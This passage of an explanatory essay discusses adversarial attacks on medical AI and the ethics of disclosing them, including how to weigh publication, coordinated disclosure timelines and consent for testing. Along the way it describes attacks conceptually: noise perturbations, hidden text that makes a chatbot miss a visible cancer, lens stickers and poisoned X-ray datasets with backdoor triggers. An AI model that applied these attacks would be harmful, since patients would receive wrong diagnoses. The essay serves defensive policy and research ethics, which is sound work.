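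A pass mark for performance at unfamiliar hospitals would make more sense. If the minimum sensitivity were 85%, the Thai chest X-ray system would have passed at the hospital that supplied its training data but failed with an average of 82% across the thirteen others. This test would measure the errors that patients actually face, without assumptions about an attacker.

Rare diseases would be hard to test for. If pneumothorax were as rare as in the Thai collection, a tester would need about 185,000 X-rays to find 100 cases. If the model then caught 85 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 77% to 91%. Regulators could pool results from several hospitals, but that might hide poor performance at one of them. They could also require manufacturers to add common features such as ink, rulers and side markers to existing images and report how often the diagnosis changes. That would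 be cheap, and it might have caught the faults in the skin classifiers before anyone used them.

### Acting early or waiting

Finlayson and colleagues asked whether health care should deal with adversarial examples now or wait until medical AI had stabilized. They compared the choice with the design of the early internet. In 1984, Jerome Saltzer and colleagues described leaving many problems to users at the ends of the network instead of solving them in advance within it. Jonathan Zittrain, who co-wrote the *Science* article with Finlayson, calls this the procrastination principle. It keeps a system simple and flexible and avoids effort on problems that may never arise.

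Acting early could make hospitals safer before attacks become common, but it could also tie them to rules based on the wrong threats. Finlayson and colleagues opposed keeping vulnerable algorithms out of use until they were resistant enough, because patients would lose the benefits and adequate resistance was not close. They were right that it would take a long time. More than seven years later, adversarially trained medical models still get many attacked images wrong.

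They were also right to worry about guessing the wrong threat. A rule written in 2019 would probably have required tests with calculated noise, the attack researchers understood best at the time. Those tests would not have revealed that hidden text can make a chatbot miss a visible cancer.

However, the procrastination principle suits the internet better than hospitals. Internet users can install new software in minutes, but Finlayson and colleagues note that medical computer systems are notoriously hard to update. Waiting does little harm only if a hospital can act quickly once an attack appears. The hospital might also not learn in time that it should stop waiting, because so few attacks have been reported and there is so little chance of detecting one.

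Some measures, such as image hashes and provenance records, don't require anyone to predict the attack. A provenance record can also show that most of the diseased patients in the training data came from one scanner. Testing a classifier at each new hospital is worthwhile even if no one ever attacks the classifier. Compulsory adversarial training is a much riskier early step, because it can reduce accuracy for every patient to resist an attack that may never happen.

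## Should researchers publish attacks on medical AI?

Hospitals can't prepare for an attack they have never heard of. In the *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Samuel Finlayson reported that senior people at hospitals and insurers were investing heavily in machine learning but generally didn't know that adversarial examples existed. Finlayson gave this as the main reason for writing the *Science* article.

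Developers also need published attacks to test their defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke defences from thirteen papers, and the teams behind twelve of them confirmed the results. If the attack methods had stayed secret, a manufacturer might have built one of these defences into a product and trusted it.

The first attacks on medical classifiers also revealed little new about the methods. FGSM and PGD were already public, and a skilled attacker could have guessed that the PGD attack Finlayson and colleagues used would work on medical images.

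### What publication can cost

Working code lowers the skill an attacker needs. The formula for FGSM fits on one line, but adapting an attack to a heart tracing or a phone camera took researchers considerable work. Anyone who downloads their code can skip that work. Ghosh and colleagues released the code for their attack on medical chatbots, even though they reported that it affected two commercial models.

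There could also be a market for such tools. Finlayson's FAQ puts US hospitals' spending on billing at up to $99,000 per physician per year, and says some health care providers were already buying software to optimise their claims. A company serving these customers could turn published code into a product that clinics could use without understanding how it works.

Hospitals are slow to repair their software. Finlayson and colleagues note that as late as 2013 most hospitals recorded diagnoses with a coding system from 1978, although its successor had come out in 1990. Replacing a coding system is a far bigger job than updating one classifier, but attackers may need only hours to exploit a flaw. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, cite a finding that attackers used more than half of all widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure.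 That figure excludes flaws that few attackers used.

Publication can also cause alarm. A headline about AI that misdiagnoses every X-ray is likely to omit that the attacker had the model's weights, and a patient who reads it may refuse a useful test. Finlayson wrote the FAQ partly out of worry about being misread, and stressed in it that all the authors were optimistic about medical machine learning and did not want to slow it down. Nobody knows how many patients such reports have deterred. Researchers can at least reduce the risk by stating what access the attacker needed wherever they state the success rate.

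### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to weigh these effects. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether attackers can use it. They also ask whether defenders already knew of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone affected.

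An invented example shows how the factors interact. Suppose attackers already exploit a secret flaw at a steady rate, and it would stay in use for T months if nobody disclosed it. Publication multiplies the rate of attacks by k but prompts a fix, which reaches every hospital after D months. Publication then reduces the total number of attacks if

k · D < T.

Suppose k is 10 and T is 36. If the fix takes one month after publication, hospitals suffer as many attacks as they would in ten months of secrecy, instead of 36. If it takes a year, they suffer 120 months' worth. Warning the manufacturer privately and publishing only after every hospital has the fix would reduce that 120 to 12. If no fix exists, publication can only add attacks, unless it leads hospitals to protect themselves in some other way.

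Shevlane and Dafoe use similar reasoning to explain why computer security favours openness. Programmers can often write a patch for a flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases.

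Their conclusion doesn't carry over directly to medicine, because they were mainly concerned with people who misuse AI, for example to fake a chief executive's voice on the phone. To defend against that, people have to change how they recognise each other. A hospital with a vulnerable classifier can have a doctor read every image first, or switch the classifier off. Medical AI therefore falls somewhere between software and master keys in how easily defenders can respond.

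The early warnings were valuable because hospitals and insurers had apparently not heard of this weakness, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe expected large technology companies to discover many weaknesses for themselves. Another demonstration that PGD defeats an undefended X-ray classifier would add much less today. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the field still emphasises attacks too much compared with defences.

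Publication most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. In medicine, these probably include billing-software companies and clinic employees who can program. Publishing the code also helps less skilled people, and publishing trained weights helps those who can't afford to train a surrogate model.

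Withholding attack code may protect less than it did in 2020, because an AI agent that can find security flaws by itself could probably rebuild many attacks from a clear description. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) discusses such agents.

Shevlane and Dafoe would reject the defence that the methods were already public. They ask researchers to consider what rule they would want the whole field to follow, rather than how little one paper adds. This makes little difference to the 2018 paper, since no rule adopted then could have withdrawn FGSM or PGD. It matters more for later work, in which different teams smoothed perturbations for heart tracings, adapted them to cameras and found single patterns that damage several pathology models. Each step was modest, but together they have removed many of the obstacles that attackers faced in 2018.

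### A weakness without a patch

Computer security depends on knowing which products have flaws. A publicly known flaw usually gets a number in a catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). A hospital's security software checks the programs it finds against the catalogue and reports any with a listed flaw. The hospital then installs a newer version.

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine-learning methods got CVE numbers, as software flaws do. Their example came from the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws. The centre warned that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method, can be made to give arbitrary wrong answers. It had nobody in particular to notify, because no list shows which products use which algorithms. The weakness scored 10,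 the maximum on the standard severity scale. Spring and colleagues thought this score was probably unreasonable, since it is based on a bad case such as a car crash, regardless of how the classifier is used.

Hospitals also had no patch to install. Spring and colleagues wrote that nobody knew, even in principle, how to prevent these attacks, and adversarial training still offers only partial protection. Hospitals can reduce the risk with image hashes or independent readings by doctors, but they can't remove the weakness as they would a programming error.

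*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) found only two CVE entries for machine learning and proposed a separate process for flaws in trained models. A list of these flaws would be useful even without patches, because a hospital could find out that its classifier uses the same foundation model as a classifier that researchers have already attacked.

### How much should manufacturers keep secret?

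Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of clinical systems not to publish the network's architecture, its starting weights or extensive details of its training data. Withholding these details would make it harder for an outsider to train a good surrogate model. Yet they released their own code and all their trained models.

The two positions don't strictly conflict, because the advice applies only to systems meant for clinical use and the released models were for research. But an attacker could use these models as surrogates, especially against a product with the same architecture and pre-training. This would give the attacker only limited help, since someone with a public image collection could train a similar model. The release also lets other researchers check results that might persuade a company to redesign its product.

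They also suggest avoiding pre-training on everyday photographs, provided that this doesn't make the diagnoses much worse. That condition was hard to meet in their own experiments, where the retinal models performed clearly worse without pre-training. Patients would get those worse diagnoses even though they may never face an attack. With the full lymph-node data, pre-training had improved neither the diagnoses nor the attacks, so dropping it would make no difference to either.

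Secrecy about training data is harder to defend. Bortsova and colleagues want evaluation methods and test data to stay public so that others can judge a system's safety, but they advise against publishing detailed information about the patients, scanners and procedures behind the training images. Doctors need some of that information. Finlayson's FAQ recommends asking how any system's training patients compare with those it will be used on. Researchers were able to expose the COVID-19 classifier's reliance on letters and shoulder positions because they knew where its training images came from.

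Hiding the training data may not stop an attack, since attacks built on surrogate models trained on other patients fooled Bortsova's pre-trained retinal model. A manufacturer would do better to keep the weights secret and describe the training data openly. Regulators and hospitals could inspect further details in confidence. Finlayson and colleagues expect peer review to make most architectures public anyway.

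### Warning the manufacturer first

In coordinated disclosure, researchers report a flaw privately, give the company time to fix it, and then publish. Lent and colleagues looked for this practice in 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks and defences for language models. None reported it, and 41 did not discuss ethics at all. Many of the papers tested old public models or models the researchers had trained themselves, which makes the lack of disclosure less serious. However, more than a third of the papers came without usable code, so defenders often got neither an early warning nor the means to test their own systems.

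Lent and colleagues recommend contacting those affected 60 to 90 days before publication. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* adds that this duty is the same whether a person or an AI agent found the flaw. It also recommends that journals and conferences require an assessment of how a paper could help attackers and defenders.

Medical device makers already have a timetable for disclosing and fixing security flaws. In its 2016 guidance for devices on sale, the FDA recommends that manufacturers adopt a coordinated disclosure policy and acknowledge each report they receive. Manufacturers must normally report a flaw to the agency if it poses an unacceptable risk to patients. The FDA does not intend to enforce this requirement if no death or serious harm is known and the manufacturer warns customers within 30 days, distributes a fix within 60 days, and belongs to a group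 that shares security information. US law has since required makers of cyber devices to have a vulnerability plan, which must include coordinated disclosure according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

The 2016 guidance defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include adversarial examples, but the vulnerabilities it mentions are conventional ones, such as open network ports and fixed passwords. A manufacturer could reasonably ask what counts as a fix when retraining only lowers an attack's success rate. The guidance sometimes allows a protective measure instead of a fix, as long as it reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

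### Three cases

The table applies these norms to three situations. The 30-day limit comes from the FDA and the 60 to 90 days from Lent and colleagues. The other entries are judgements, not established rules.

| What researchers have found | Whom to tell first | What to withhold | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on a research model built from public data | Usually nobody; the developer of any public foundation model involved | Usually nothing; ready-made perturbations that work on products | No delay, or 60–90 days if products share the foundation model |
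| A flaw in a named device on sale | The manufacturer, then the regulator if it does not respond | The working attack and its exact settings | Hospitals get a warning within 30 days; results follow after 60–90 days, and the attack itself after a fix or an agreed date |
| Poisoned images in a public dataset | Those who maintain and host the dataset, then developers known to have used it | The trigger and the list of poisoned images | The public gets a warning within days and the details after 60–90 days |

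Finlayson's first attacks belong in the top row. No hospital used the three models, so delaying publication would have protected no patients. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* sets a good example by notifying the developers of every broken defence before publication and offering them the adversarial images.

An attack on a shared foundation model justifies a short period of notice before publication, but not permanent secrecy. Anyone who had the finished noise pattern that Wang and colleagues made for pathology models could add it to a slide without any expertise. But the pattern took only minutes to calculate, so withholding it would hardly delay a competent programmer.

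For the second case, suppose researchers find that a transparent sticker on the lens makes an authorised device miss melanomas. The manufacturer may have to retrain the model, test it and perhaps submit the new version to the FDA, which could easily take more than 60 days. Hospitals need a warning well before then. In one FDA example, a manufacturer tells hospitals to disconnect a device from the network until a patch is ready. Here, even without knowing the pattern on the sticker, staff could inspect the lens and have a dermatologist check every mole that the software clears.

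Withholding the pattern prevents other researchers from confirming the result. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) publishes anonymised results but withholds the private targets and instructions for exploiting them while disclosure is pending, and acknowledges that this limits how far others can rerun the tests. Researchers and the manufacturer need to agree on an end date at the start, so that the manufacturer can't prolong the secrecy indefinitely by never finishing a fix.

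Researchers who find a flaw sometimes have no manufacturer to tell. Lent and colleagues discuss an imagined implant that has a serious flaw and whose maker has gone out of business. Telling patients respects their right to know but may frighten people who can do nothing about the flaw. The choice is easier with a diagnostic classifier, because a hospital can stop using it. The researchers should tell the regulator and the hospitals directly.

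Poisoned data are harder to deal with because the damage remains in trained models even after the dataset is withdrawn. Lent and colleagues describe the case of LAION-5B, a huge public collection used to train image models. Its creators took it offline after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, but companies with models already trained on it had to decide whether to retrain them or accept the risk. Deleting 250 poisoned X-rays would likewise leave the backdoor in every model already trained on them.

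Manufacturers need the trigger to test their models, but anyone else who learns it can use it against models that are still in service. Even a list of the poisoned files would reveal the trigger, since anyone with a copy of the dataset could open them and look for the mark. The public warning should therefore name the dataset and the affected version but leave out the list. But it may not be known who all downloaded a public dataset, and a small company outside the private group can't test its model until the details become public.

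A route for future poisoning is easier to close. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) presented two ways to get malicious examples into large datasets gathered from the web, and studied both on ten datasets. It also supplied patches that let the most popular program for downloading such datasets check the integrity of the files, so the researchers could publish the attack with a partial remedy.

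### One flaw, many products

A weakness in a public foundation model may affect a dozen companies' products, and coordinated disclosure usually means writing to each company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. The paper also introduces a system that produces one standard report, which a researcher can send to several developers and coordination centres at once.

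This could save weeks when a flaw affects many pathology products, but it would need to be adapted to medicine. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, none of which was a hospital or a health regulator. A researcher would still have to find out which products contain the flawed model, a gap that Spring and colleagues had identified six years earlier.

### Testing doctors, hospitals and products

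Researchers don't always need a company's permission to test its product. Lent and colleagues describe the usual norm in computer security: people may probe software on their own equipment, even if the licence forbids it, but should get consent before testing someone else's servers. Under this norm, researchers may test a skin-cancer app without permission if it runs entirely on their own phone, but should get the company's consent if the app sends photographs to its servers for analysis.

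A strict consent rule would let companies block unwelcome tests. No manufacturer accepted the offer from the team that wanted to attack commercial eye-diagnosis models. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) warns that organisations may prefer not to learn about weaknesses in their AI systems. *To Err is AI* (2024) therefore calls for legal protection for independent testers, even where a company has no reporting programme. In the United States, Department of Justice guidelines from 2022 advise against prosecuting good-faith security research, but Lent and colleagues point out that no law guarantees this.

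Tests inside a hospital always need the hospital's permission. Mirsky and colleagues had permission for their network test, and they used a medical dummy, so no patient's diagnosis was at risk.

Researchers can't tell doctors everything in advance, because a radiologist who expects forged scans will look for them. The radiologists in Mirsky's first test and those in Tordjman's study did not know what the researchers were testing. A fair approach is to ask doctors to join a study that withholds some information, explain the deception afterwards and let them withdraw their results. Publishing individual scores also needs care. Zhou and colleagues listed five breast radiologists by number and years of experience, and coworkers might easily recognise the one with less than a year.

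Adding forged scans to a hospital's real queue would be the most realistic test and the hardest to justify. Even if the researchers used invented names and removed the scans before anyone acted on the results, each scan would take a radiologist's time away from real patients. The head of the department would have to approve the test and be able to stop it at once, and the radiologists should at least know that such tests take place, even if they aren't told when.
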